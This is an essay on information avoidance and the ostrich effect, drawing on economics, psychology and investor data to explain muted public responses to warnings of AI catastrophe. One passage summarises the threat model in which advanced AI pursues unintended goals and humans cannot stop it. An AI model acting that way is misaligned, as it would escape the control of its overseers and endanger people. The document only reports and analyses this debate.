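# Information avoidance and the ostrich effect in public responses to warnings of AI catastrophe

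## What information avoidance is and why it is invoked to explain the response to AI warnings

Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something that one knows is available and easy to get, usually because the news may be unwelcome. Economists and psychologists have studied it mainly among investors and medical patients, and they use the phrase "ostrich effect" for avoidance that grows when people expect bad news. Since at least 2023, campaigners and some researchers have used the idea to explain why most people carry on as before even though prominent scientists and AI company staff say in public that advanced AI could kill everyone.

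Nancy Wexler, an American psychologist, had a 50% chance of inheriting Huntington's disease, the incurable brain disorder that killed her mother and that destroys control of movement. She led a research team that kept returning to Venezuela for 22 years and collected more than 4,000 blood samples from families there. In 1983 this work gave geneticists a marker for the gene, which let them test whether a healthy person was likely to develop the disease. *The researcher who didn’t want to know* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Wexler had always assumed she would take such a test, and that two-thirds of the people from Huntington's families she had asked said they would too. She never took it, and wrote, "I preferred to meet the devil when he was on my doorstep."

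Her sister Alice declined too. In CBS News' *Two sisters, one horrible disease* (1986), a television interview from when both were still undecided, Alice said that she would like to know she did not have the gene but absolutely did not want to know if she did, and no test could guarantee her only the good news.

The result would have been useful even without a treatment. Alice said she might have been tempted only by the chance to have biological children without fear of passing on the gene. Nancy also wanted children, and tried a form of in vitro fertilisation that let her avoid learning whether any embryo carried it. She didn't ask a neurologist for the truth until 2019, when she needed a diagnosis to join a drug trial. The researchers halted the trial before she could start because the drug was making people worse. Neither sister regrets her choice.

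### Definition and forms

In *Information Avoidance*, a review of work in economics and psychology, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) set two conditions for what they call active avoidance: the person must be aware that the information exists, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would turn it down even if it were free. Paying to stay ignorant is the clearest sign, because no hidden expense or effort in finding out can explain it. In one example they cite, participants gave up $10 rather than receive a herpes test result. Wexler clearly meets the first condition. It is a little less clear that she meets the second, because she worried about the social as well as the psychological consequences of a positive result, and a result with social consequences is not entirely free.

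These conditions exclude a good deal of ordinary ignorance. Attention is scarce, and economists call it "rational inattention" when people sensibly reserve it for what is most useful to them. Golman and colleagues do not count this as avoidance, because reading anything takes time. A nurse who scrolls past a long article on AI safety after a night shift is not avoiding information unless she would also have scrolled past it on a free afternoon. The definition depends on what she would have done if reading took no time or effort, which an outsider can rarely observe. But people can avoid information even when they have no doubt about its content. Someone who knows that their bank account is empty may still not log in to see the balance.

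The simplest form of information avoidance is not looking, which Golman and colleagues call physical avoidance. People leave a newspaper unread, or keep away from someone likely to raise a topic. Skipping coverage of AI dangers is physical avoidance, and so is changing the subject when a friend brings them up.

Inattention starts once the information has arrived. Golman and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment in which Brock and Balloun presented speeches obscured by noise, which listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech that rejected the link between smoking and cancer than one that supported it, and nonsmokers did the reverse. The everyday equivalent would be leaving the radio on during an interview about human extinction but not listening.

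A person can also listen closely and still draw the wrong conclusion. In a study by Babcock and colleagues that the review counts among the strongest, negotiators read the papers of a legal case and were paid for accurately predicting the judge's ruling. Those who knew which side they represented before reading the papers made far more biased predictions than those who found out afterwards, and they failed to settle more often. Someone who hears an AI researcher's warning and decides that the researcher must be after money may be interpreting the warning in a similarly biased way.

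Forgetting can also be a form of information avoidance. Shu and Gino found that participants who had cheated on a task later recalled fewer items from a moral code, even when paid to remember accurately. Someone who is frightened by a documentary about AI in September and can hardly recall it by November might be doing something similar, but ordinary forgetting is common enough to make motivated forgetting very hard to establish. Golman and colleagues also include self-handicapping, in which people choose tasks that are too easy or too hard for them so that the outcome reveals little about their ability. This has no obvious parallel in responses to AI warnings.

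Biased interpretation is hard to identify in responses to AI warnings. Golman and colleagues define avoidance broadly enough to cover any process that keeps a person from the conclusions "an unbiased perusal" would lead to. A blood test can show whether someone carries the Huntington's mutation, but experts have no agreed answer on extinction from AI, so anyone who calls a dismissal of the warning biased has already assumed that the warning is sound. Researchers can tell when people have not looked at the information, and often when they have not paid attention to it, without first deciding whether the warning is sound.

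### The ostrich

The name "ostrich effect" comes from finance. In *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields of financial assets*, Galai and Sade (2006) compared the returns on a liquid asset, which investors can readily sell, with those on an illiquid one. The liquid asset returned more, and the gap widened in periods of greater uncertainty. Taxes, risk and transaction costs could not account for it. They suggested that liquid assets come with a steady flow of market news, which some investors would rather avoid. They chose the name because people believe that ostriches deal with danger by pretending it is not there. Later economists applied it to investors who look at their portfolios less when the market is down, which is now the usual sense.

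Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand. According to Live Science's *Do ostriches really bury their heads in the sand?* (Blackman, 2024), an ostrich that spots a predator may flatten itself on the ground so that it looks like a rock or a mound. The legend probably goes back to the Roman naturalist Pliny the Elder, though he described the ostrich as hiding its head in bushes (Blackman, 2024).

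### Four look-alikes

Silence about a danger has several possible causes, and four of them are easy to mistake for avoidance.

People can't choose to avoid a warning they don't know exists, and some people have never heard the warnings about AI. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after "millions discovered" that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. Researchers had been doing so publicly for years. If Axios was right that millions had only just learned of the debate, their earlier silence was not avoidance.

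Others have heard the warnings and find them dull. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial on the public's indifference to the same news, called doomsday "passé" and said that after nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves, AI "just needs to get in line". Unlike an avoider, a bored reader feels no dread and would not mind hearing the gist in a sentence.

Disbelief is harder to separate from avoidance. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. A reader who takes that view has received the warnings and judged them. The judgement may be mistaken, and fear may have contributed to it, but we cannot tell either from the judgement alone.

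Finally, a person may accept the warning but see nothing to do about it. They lack a sense of efficacy, the belief that some action would reduce the danger and that they can take it. In a comment on their little-noticed forum post *To know or not to know*, arisAlexis (2025) remarked that learning one may die adds no value if one can't do anything to change it. Information has instrumental value only if it leads to a better decision, and on this view the warning can't lead to one.

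But information is often both useless and dreaded. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, let geneticists sequence his genome on condition that they withhold its prediction for Alzheimer's disease. KALW (2012) quoted his reason: "There's nothing you can do to prevent it." But someone who merely had no use for the prediction would have little reason to insist that it be withheld, and Watson had watched his grandmother die of the disease. His behaviour fits avoidance, but a survey that recorded only his stated reason would misclassify him as someone who had no use for the information.

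These distinctions matter to anyone who wants the public to respond. Publicity helps people who have not heard the warnings, better evidence may persuade people who disbelieve them, and a credible plan gives people who feel powerless something to do. A more frightening message could make avoidance worse among people who already avoid the subject.

### The warnings, and the claim about the response to them

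An AI catastrophe warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower most or all people. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems pursue what people want, and that people might be unable to stop one that pursued something else. The danger does not depend on the system being malicious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this danger in a 2014 book, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

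Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, set off the panic of September 2026 by accusing the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called that figure "not unreasonable". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It.

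Members of the public who doubt the warnings have support from other experts, who dispute both the numbers and the practice of producing them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compared two forecasts. Nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with a better than average record of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%, and the chance of AI killing even a tenth of the population at only 2.1%. The periods differ, but the gap is still very large. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the low figures are probably closer to the truth and takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus,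 a longstanding critic of the AI industry, as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but gives a plausible and disconcerting account of the thinking inside the companies.

Campaigners tend to explain the weak response differently. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, titled a 2023 essay for Time *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, after the film in which politicians and the public ignore an approaching comet. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he wrote that the most influential responses had been a mixture of "denial, mockery, and resignation". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, identifies three psychological barriers. It puts a universal tendency to avoid reminders of death first, ahead of a poor grasp of exponential growth and a lack of personal reference points. It concludes that confronting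 people directly with extinction may not be a viable strategy.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, gives the fullest statement of this explanation in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It argues that people dislike bad news, above all about their own death, and protect themselves through denial and compartmentalisation, which means keeping a belief separate from the rest of life. They laugh the subject off, which makes others afraid to raise it. Politicians may avoid it altogether for fear of saying something wrong. People who hear scientists' warnings look for other explanations, such as company hype or a doomsday cult, which PauseAI thinks appeal chiefly because they are comforting. Those who do take the danger seriously can end up feeling powerless.

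Much of this is not information avoidance. A politician who fears ridicule is protecting a reputation, and powerlessness only resembles avoidance. PauseAI also lists technical jargon and people's difficulty with very large numbers, neither of which has anything to do with unwelcome news. That leaves denial, compartmentalisation and the comfort of a rival explanation, and here PauseAI treats disbelief as a symptom of fear. This is risky because if rejecting the warning is evidence of fear, nothing a sceptic does can count against the theory. The ostrich effect suggests a fairer test. Avoidance should be most common among people who half suspect that the warning is true, since thorough sceptics have little to dread from reading more about it.

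PauseAI offers one first-hand account, from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who came late to worrying about AI catastrophe. He said of the delay, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it." This is a direct admission of avoidance, but Bengio was looking back, and unlike most of the public, he had decades of his own work at stake.

Both sides can also explain their opponents' views psychologically. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who blame complacency and denial for delays in AI safety. It also records two who say that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, and one who attributes the whole discussion of extinction to male status anxiety.

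How much avoidance could explain also depends on which response is missing. People can engage with an issue by paying attention to it, talking about it, or taking civic action such as writing to a representative, donating or joining a protest. A person can easily follow every story about AI and discuss it at dinner without ever writing a letter. PauseAI complains that most people who learn about extinction risks carry on "as if they have learned nothing". That complaint is about people who have already paid attention and then not acted. Avoidance most directly affects attention and talk. It can explain missing action only among people who would have acted if they had let themselves learn more or keep in mind what they had already heard.

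## Theory: why a person would refuse free information

In standard economic theory, information is worth having only because it leads to better decisions. A person who decides alone can't lose from free information, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. But free information can hurt someone who faces an opponent. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who chooses not to ask members whether they would accept management's first offer, because he bargains better while management is unsure how little they would take. Someone with no opponent has no such reason to refuse, so her refusal looks like a mistake.

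### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires, and she is deciding whether to lock money away in a pension. Saving the money means giving up 40 units of enjoyment now. The pension will be worth 50 units if she lives to draw it and nothing if she doesn't. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, it is worth 45 on average, so she can expect to gain 5 units by saving.

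Someone now offers her a free briefing. It will raise her estimate to 30% with probability 1/3, or lower it to zero with probability 2/3. The two outcomes must average to her current 10%, because if she expected the briefing to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. After good news she saves and ends up 10 ahead. After bad news the pension is worth only 35, so she spends the money and breaks even. Her average gain is about 6.67, which is 1.67 more than without the briefing. She could also ignore the briefing, save either way, and still average 5, so the briefing cannot lower her average gain.

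The same argument holds in general. Let U(a, s) be a person's payoff from action a when the state of the world is s. Without information, she must choose one action for all states, and her best expected payoff is max E[U(a, s)]. If she will receive a message m, she can choose a separate action for each message, and her expected payoff is E[max E[U(a, s) | m]]. This is never smaller than the first payoff, because after any message she can still choose the action she would have chosen without it. The difference is the instrumental value of the information.

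That value is zero when no message would change what she does. If the pension were worth 60 instead of 50, she would save even at a 30% chance of catastrophe, so the briefing would be worth nothing to her.

### Adding dread

All this assumes that beliefs matter only because they affect decisions. But the woman also has to live for decades with whatever she comes to believe. Economists use the term "anticipatory utility" for the pleasure or dread people feel now about the future. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to include such feelings.

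In *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, Kőszegi (2003) applied their approach to patients. In his model, a patient can learn her diagnosis for free and use it to choose a treatment, but her mood depends on how healthy she expects to be. She avoids the doctor if the expected harm of bad news to her mood outweighs the benefit of better treatment. That benefit is never negative, as in the standard result, but the effect on her mood can be positive or negative.

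Suppose the woman with the pension feels dread equal to 100p² when she puts the chance of catastrophe at p. Her dread is 1 without the briefing. With it, her dread would be 9 after bad news and 0 after good news, or 3 on average. The briefing would therefore add an average of 2 to her dread, while the better decisions it allows are worth only 1.67 to her, so she declines it. She would accept it if those decisions were worth more than 2.

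But dread doesn't have to follow a square. The table compares three people who feel the same dread at today's probability of 10%, but whose dread changes differently as the probability changes.

| Dread at probability p | At 0% | At 10% | At 30% | Average after briefing | Effect of briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100p² | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | Adds 2 |
| 10p | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | None |
| √(10p) | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 | Removes 0.42 |

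In the first row, dread grows faster than the probability, so bad news would add more dread than good news would remove. Kőszegi calls such a person information-averse. In the second row, the two effects cancel out, so the briefing matters only for her decision, and she takes it. The person in the third row feels most of her dread as soon as catastrophe becomes a real possibility. She is already so worried at 10% that bad news can't make her feel much worse, while good news would be an enormous relief. She would want the briefing even if it couldn't help her decide anything. Dread alone therefore does not predict avoidance, and a survey that measured only how worried people are could not distinguish these three cases.

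Unlike the briefing in the example, no real briefing on AI could lower anyone's estimate to zero, because experts disagree too much. As Golman and colleagues explain, Caplin and Leahy's approach also covers people who avoid incomplete information because it would leave them anxious about something they can't resolve. A reader who suspects that an article will leave the question unanswered may reasonably prefer not to start it.

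### What dread cannot explain

Kőszegi also worked out when anxiety will not keep people away, and several of his results limit how much it can explain about AI.

Useful news is almost never worth avoiding if it can change a person's beliefs only slightly. If a briefing could move the woman only from 10% to 9% or 11%, with equal probability, her average dread under the squared formula would rise from 1 to 1.01. The benefit of a useful diagnosis easily outweighs that increase. Kőszegi therefore concludes that fear keeps patients away only in serious cases, the reverse of what standard theory would predict. His example is a patient who is too afraid to see a doctor about a lump in her breast but readily sees one about an equally annoying inflammation.

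Patients also have no reason to avoid a diagnosis if every possible condition is perfectly treatable, since then no diagnosis is bad news. And anxiety about a diagnosis cannot explain why people skip precautions that need no diagnosis, such as washing their hands or putting on sunscreen. This second limit makes it harder to blame avoidance for the lack of public action on AI. In this model, fear of learning more doesn't explain why someone who already puts the risk at 10% fails to write to her representative, because she can write without knowing whether the risk is really 5% or 20%.

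Under somewhat restrictive assumptions, an anxious patient goes either to the best doctor she can find or to no doctor at all, because anyone who can bear a vague diagnosis gains more from a precise one. If the same were true of AI, people who avoid the subject would skip it entirely, and people who read weak articles about AI danger would not be doing so to protect themselves from strong ones.

Golman and colleagues, following the economists Eliaz and Spiegler, note a serious weakness in the model. It makes a person's dislike of information independent of her prior belief. The worked example has this problem. Suppose the woman starts at 50% instead of 10%, and a briefing will again raise her estimate by 20 points with probability 1/3 or lower it by 10 points with probability 2/3. Her average dread rises from 25 to 27, the same increase of 2 as before. The squared formula therefore produces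 no ostrich effect.

### A danger that one citizen can hardly affect

For most people, a warning about AI has almost no instrumental value, because one letter or one vote is very unlikely to change how companies or governments handle the technology. Economists expect people to seek out information they can use, and the evidence from medicine supports this. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi that Golman and colleagues describe, 33% to 47% of people wanted a genetic test when no treatment existed, and 80% to 93% wanted it when one did.

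A warning can still be useful in two cases. First, it might change a person's private decisions, such as whether to have children, even if she can do nothing about the danger. Second, it can matter to someone who cares a great deal about strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of one person's campaigning would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. That would hardly improve her own odds of survival, but with about eight billion people alive, it would save eight lives on average.

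For everyone else, very slight dread is enough to justify looking away. Kőszegi's result about small news does not apply, because it assumes that the patient gains something from knowing. If nothing a person might read would change what she does, even dread of 0.01 is reason enough not to read it. But so is lack of interest, since reading takes time. Most people are in this situation, where avoidance and indifference lead to the same behaviour.

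Indifference and dread predict different responses to a more serious warning. A person who skipped the subject because it seemed minor should read more if she hears that the risk is larger than she thought, while one who skipped it out of dread may read less.

### Attention and suspicion

In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) built a model in which avoidance depends on what people already suspect. They assume that knowing something for certain affects a person's feelings more than suspecting it.

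The investor in the model can't help hearing how the stock market has done, which gives her a rough idea of how her own shares have done. She can then log in to see the exact figure, or wait until a later date when she will find out anyway. At each date she compares the news with a benchmark, roughly the level of wealth she has got used to.

Logging in strengthens an investor's feelings about the news by a proportion α. It also resets her benchmark, so she has nothing left to be disappointed about later. If she doesn't log in, a fraction θ of the market news remains unabsorbed, and she feels it later.

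Suppose the market news implies a gain or loss of p and, for simplicity, that the investor minds losses as much as she enjoys gains. If she looks, she feels (1 + α)p now and on average nothing later. If she doesn't, she feels p now and θp later. Looking is therefore better by (α − θ)p.

With α = 0.5, θ = 0.2 and an expected loss of 10, looking lowers the investor's utility by 15 at once, while not looking lowers it by 10 now and 2 later. She is 3 better off not looking. After an expected gain of 10, the signs reverse and she is better off looking. This tendency to look after good news but not after bad is the ostrich effect. But if θ is 0.8, not looking after a loss lowers her utility by 10 now and 8 later, so she prefers to look. Karlsson and colleagues call this an anti-ostrich effect. If she minds losses more than she enjoys gains, she will also avoid looking when the market has been flat,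 because looking makes her more sensitive to whatever she finds. Any chance to make a useful trade gives her a reason to look.

An AI headline is like the market news, and opening the article is like logging in to check a portfolio. Someone who has just read that a Nobel laureate considers 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction expects the article to be grim and doesn't open it. A headline about a safety breakthrough should make her more likely to read on. The comparison is imperfect because an investor soon learns what her shares are worth anyway, while a reader may never get a final answer about AI. Since she may never have to feel the distress she is putting off, she has less reason to get it over with by reading now.

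Karlsson and colleagues point out that an investor who keeps ignoring her losses judges each new piece of news against an outdated benchmark, and is hurt again each time. People who never come to terms with a danger might likewise be upset again by each new headline. Golman and colleagues describe a study of patients after bowel surgery that supports the idea. Six months later, those whose operation was irreversible were about as happy as the general population, while those who might have it reversed had become steadily more miserable. Avoiding information can prolong this kind of uncertainty. The investor in the model forecasts her own feelings correctly, but people who don't may avoid information that would make them feel better.

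### Hope that costs little

In the theories so far, the person holds unbiased beliefs and chooses whether to change them. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, suggest that the beliefs themselves may be too hopeful. They assume that people hold whatever beliefs give them the highest average wellbeing over a lifetime, counting both the pleasure of looking forward to good things and the harm from acting on false hopes.

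A little optimism nearly always does a person more good than harm. Believing that things will go slightly better than the evidence suggests improves her mood in proportion to the error, while a small departure from the best decision does very little harm. Someone who should save £200 a month and saves £195 will barely notice the difference when she retires. As the error grows, the harm from worse decisions increases faster than the benefit to her mood, and at some point more optimism makes her worse off.

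Where that point lies depends on how much harm mistakes do. Brunnermeier and Parker conclude that beliefs are less rational when errors do little damage, and note that professionals such as weather forecasters make very accurate predictions. A citizen's mistaken belief about AI does her almost no harm, because it hardly affects what happens. Although people in the model cannot believe in impossible events, they can treat a possible event as impossible, so someone with nothing to gain from worrying about extinction could put the chance at zero.

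Brunnermeier and Parker describe this process as subconscious, so a person with such a belief would sincerely tell an interviewer that the warnings are nonsense. This makes the theory hard to test. A test would have to show that beliefs become more accurate when accuracy matters more. Researchers usually make accuracy matter by paying people for good predictions, but that fails here because nobody could collect the payment for correctly predicting extinction.

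A person who fully believed her own optimism would have no reason to avoid a briefing, since she would expect it to agree with her. Hope can cause avoidance only if she is at least dimly aware that the evidence is worse than she lets herself think. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2023) make this assumption explicit in *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control*. The person in their model knows how bad the harm is likely to be on average but can enjoy believing it will be milder.

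This affects whether a person refuses information even when dread is linear. Suppose the woman knows that the evidence supports 10% but lets herself believe 2%. If her dread is 10p, she feels only 0.2. A briefing would raise her belief to 10% on average, and her average dread to 1. A pessimist who believes 20% feels dread of 2, which the same briefing would halve on average. If neither can do anything about the danger, the woman refuses the briefing and the pessimist accepts it.

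When people believe they can reduce the harm, mild optimists in the model start to want the information and only strong optimists still refuse it. Balietti and colleagues found in their experiment on air pollution in India that telling people how to protect themselves did not change how many avoided the information overall, though more of those who received it remembered it.

People whose careers depend on AI have more at stake than their mood. Golman and colleagues note that people grow attached to beliefs they have invested time, money or effort in. They also describe a model by Bénabou in which members of a group ignore "red flags" about a shared project. Each member's hopes depend partly on what the others believe, so denial can spread through a team. This would apply more to AI researchers than to the public, and it fits Yoshua Bengio's admission.

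### Curiosity

People avoid far less information than they would if dread were the only influence. Golman and colleagues consider this the main weakness of theories in which bad news hurts more than good news pleases, because such theories imply that people should avoid almost any information they can't use. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, many participants paid to learn the facts behind a choice even though the same option was best whatever the facts were.

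Golman and Loewenstein developed a theory in 2015 that allows for both curiosity and avoidance. Curiosity arises when a person notices a specific gap in her knowledge, and it is stronger when the question matters to her and is on her mind. Finding the answer closes the gap, but an unexpected answer also draws her attention. The more attention she gives to an unpleasant belief, the worse she feels. She seeks the answer if her curiosity is stronger than the pain she expects.

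A little curiosity would have changed the result of the worked example. The woman lost 2 to dread and gained 1.67 from the briefing, so curiosity worth more than 0.33 would have been enough for her to accept it. A frightening headline can increase both curiosity and dread, which makes its overall effect hard to predict. The online panic of September 2026 shows that alarming news about AI can attract a large audience.

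### Managing fear instead of danger

Psychologists who study health campaigns wanted to know why a frightening message about smoking or HIV persuades some people and makes others stop listening. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model as an answer.

In this model, a person who receives a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she thinks no further about it. If it frightens her, she judges her efficacy, asking first whether the recommended action would work and then whether she could carry it out. If both answers are yes, she tries to control the danger by doing what the warning recommends. If either is no, she sees no way to reduce the danger, so she tries to reduce her fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or turning against whoever raised it.

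Warnings about AI catastrophe can easily fail on response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would work. Almost anyone can write to a politician, but few can be confident that doing so would make humanity safer. Under Witte's model, we would expect fear control among people who take the warning seriously and indifference among those who don't.

Witte's idea also influenced economics. Karlsson and colleagues credit it as a source for a model by Andrew Caplin in which people either act on a health warning or, if it is too threatening, wilfully ignore it. This is consistent with survey evidence from Ferrer and colleagues, reviewed by Golman and colleagues, that people who expected to be devastated by bad medical news were less keen to receive it, unless they believed they could do something about the risk.

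The prediction that fear backfires without efficacy has weaker support. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally worked, especially when they told people what to do. They identified no circumstances in which the messages backfired. However, most experiments of this kind use forced exposure, so participants see the message whether or not they would have chosen to. Such experiments can show how people respond to a warning they have received, but not who would have avoided it.

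### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers a broader explanation of why people avoid thinking about extinction. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that humans are unusual in knowing they will die, and that this knowledge would paralyse them if they had no way to control it.

According to the theory, people respond to thoughts of death in two ways. When they are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away, tell themselves that death is a long way off, or do something practical about their health. Once the thought has left their conscious mind but still easily comes back to mind, they defend their culture's values and their own sense of worth, which give them a sense that something of them will last. In a typical experiment, American participants write about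 either their own death or an unpleasant but harmless subject. After a delay, they read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the writer who praised the country more strongly than the other participants will.

Hundreds of published experiments reported effects of this kind, but the best-known attempt to repeat one of them on a large scale failed. For *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022), 17 laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment, testing a total of 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories used a procedure that the original researchers had advised on and others designed their own, but neither version produced the effect. Defenders of the theory had objected to an early draft because some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. The published version still found no effect,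 and it concluded that the original result was either a false positive or depended on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist.

This failure weakens the theory, but it doesn't settle whether people avoid reminders of death. The experiment tested the second response, in which people defend their culture after the thought of death has faded, while looking away from a warning is part of the first. People could well dislike thinking about death even if doing so doesn't affect how they judge essays about America. The claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death therefore needs its own evidence and can't rely on the theory's reputation.

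### Who should avoid, and when

| Account | Who avoids | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory utility | People whose dread rises faster than the probability | When one source could greatly change their estimate but not their plans |
| Attention | People who already suspect bad news | After a worrying headline, but not after a reassuring one |
| Hopeful beliefs | People who let themselves believe less than they know | When being wrong costs them little |
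| Investment in a belief | People whose work depends on AI turning out well | When colleagues are also ignoring the danger |
| Extended parallel process model | People who take the threat seriously but see no response that would work | After a frightening message with no credible plan |
| Terror management theory | Almost everyone | When the warning brings their own death to mind |

The models' predictions differ most clearly for worried people. In the attention model, a person becomes more likely to look away as she expects worse news, while in Balietti and colleagues' model, pessimists look and optimists refuse. A researcher could test these predictions by asking people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, offering them an article on the subject, and recording who declines. The result would need careful interpretation, because convinced sceptics might decline out of boredom and be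 mistaken for optimists protecting their hopes.

Adding a credible plan to the warning would help separate some of the other explanations. If people feel powerless in the way Witte described, a plan should make them more willing to read. It should make little difference to people who dislike thinking about death. A researcher could test for that dislike by comparing a warning that AI will kill everyone with a warning that it will permanently take power from humanity but leave people alive. If fear of death drives people away, more of them should avoid the first warning.

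## Records of behaviour: investors' accounts and medical tests

Investment companies record each visit a customer makes to an online account, and clinics have records of which patients never came back for a test result. Researchers can use these records to learn what people did when their own money or health was at stake, without asking them.

### From prices to logins

The first evidence for the ostrich effect came from prices. In *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, Galai and Sade compared the returns on Israeli treasury bills, which are liquid short-term loans to the government, with those on equally risky but illiquid bank deposits. Investors normally demand a higher return on money they can't get at, but here they accepted a lower return on the deposits, apparently to hear less market news. Someone who checks a fluctuating investment every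 day sees far more losses than someone who checks once a year, and if losses hurt more than gains please, the daily checker enjoys the investment less. But Galai and Sade did not directly observe anyone avoiding news, so some advantage of deposits that they hadn't considered could also explain the lower return.

Karlsson and colleagues counted how often investors looked at their accounts. One of their two datasets came from the Swedish state pension system, in which people choose how to invest 2.5% of their pre-tax income. From January 2002 to October 2004, an average of 10,903 people logged in each day. Subtracting changes to investments left 9,761 daily look-ups. When the Swedish stock market stood 1% higher relative to its average over the previous four days, another 120 to 140 people looked at their accounts, an increase of just over 1%. This estimate is a little shaky because it was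 significant only at the 10% level in one of the two statistical models.

The effect was larger and clearer at Vanguard, an American investment company. Between January 2006 and June 2008, a 1% higher return was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day, roughly 4% to 6% of the daily average.

The Swedish figures also show how rarely people check their pension accounts. By 2004 the system had 5.3 million members, but only about one in 500 logged in on an average day. The rest mostly stayed away whether the market was up or down. On these estimates, a 1% fall in the market kept about 130 people in the whole country from logging in.

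### Having no trade to make

An investor may check her account less often after the market falls because she sees nothing worth buying or selling and so has no use for the information. Karlsson and colleagues considered two other explanations. Newspapers might write more about the stock market when it is rising, which would remind people to check their accounts. Or causation might run the other way, if people log in to buy shares and their buying pushes up prices.

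The second of these is unlikely, because the market moved before people logged in. In Sweden, look-ups still rose and fell with the stock index when Karlsson and colleagues held the number of trades constant (a correlation of 0.35), but trades hardly did when they held look-ups constant (0.04). They knew of no evidence that newspapers favour rising markets, but they had not measured this.

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) used daily records for individual customers instead of totals. The study followed 100,000 randomly selected Vanguard retirement accounts whose owners received no paper statements through 2007 and 2008. Total logins were 9.5% lower on days after the Dow Jones index fell. Each extra front-page story about the stock market in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal went with about 4% more logins. The drop after a fall was still about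 8% after controlling for this coverage, expected volatility and the market's movements earlier in the month.

Few of these logins had much to do with trading. The median customer logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one. Customers who logged in after a fall were about an eighth more likely to trade than those who logged in at other times. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that falling markets leave people with nothing to do, but it doesn't quite refute it, since people who had already decided to trade would be the most likely to log in.

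Weekends provide better evidence that people check their accounts for pleasure. Someone who checks on Saturday and again on Sunday learns nothing the second time, because the markets are closed. Across 92 ordinary weekends, Sicherman and colleagues found that more customers checked on both days when the market had risen beforehand. *Attention Utility* (Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that investors with brokerage accounts paid disproportionate attention to good news about their shares that they already knew.

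If people avoid checking their accounts to spare their feelings, customers who own no shares should have no reason to do so when the stock market falls. Sicherman and colleagues found 66,468 such accounts among Vanguard's full set of nearly 1.2 million. Of those whose logins clearly varied with the market, two-thirds logged in more after a fall, whereas 79% of the clear cases in the main sample logged in less. The theory had predicted that the ostrich effect would disappear in this group, but it reversed. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that bond prices may have risen as shares fell, or that bondholders enjoyed doing better than everyone else.

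However, only 13,862 of the 100,000 accounts in the main sample showed a statistically reliable pattern, partly because many people logged in too rarely to show one. In 10,962 of these accounts, the investor looked less after market falls, and in 2,900 the investor looked more. If logins had nothing to do with the market, chance alone would put roughly 2,400 accounts in each group. Chance therefore can't explain the size of the first group, though it could explain many of the accounts in the second. The habit of looking less also seems to last, since customers who did so after falls in 2007 tended to do the same in 2008, with a correlation of 0.39. The habit was stronger among men, older people and people with larger balances.

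### Looking at bad news

Very large losses had the opposite effect. In late 2008, during the financial crisis, many Vanguard customers logged in although they must have expected terrible news. Sicherman and colleagues estimate that more people logged in when the market fell by more than about 3% in a day than when it did not move. Even customers they had classified as ostriches looked more after extreme falls. Some may have been deciding whether to move their money, and others may have been curious.

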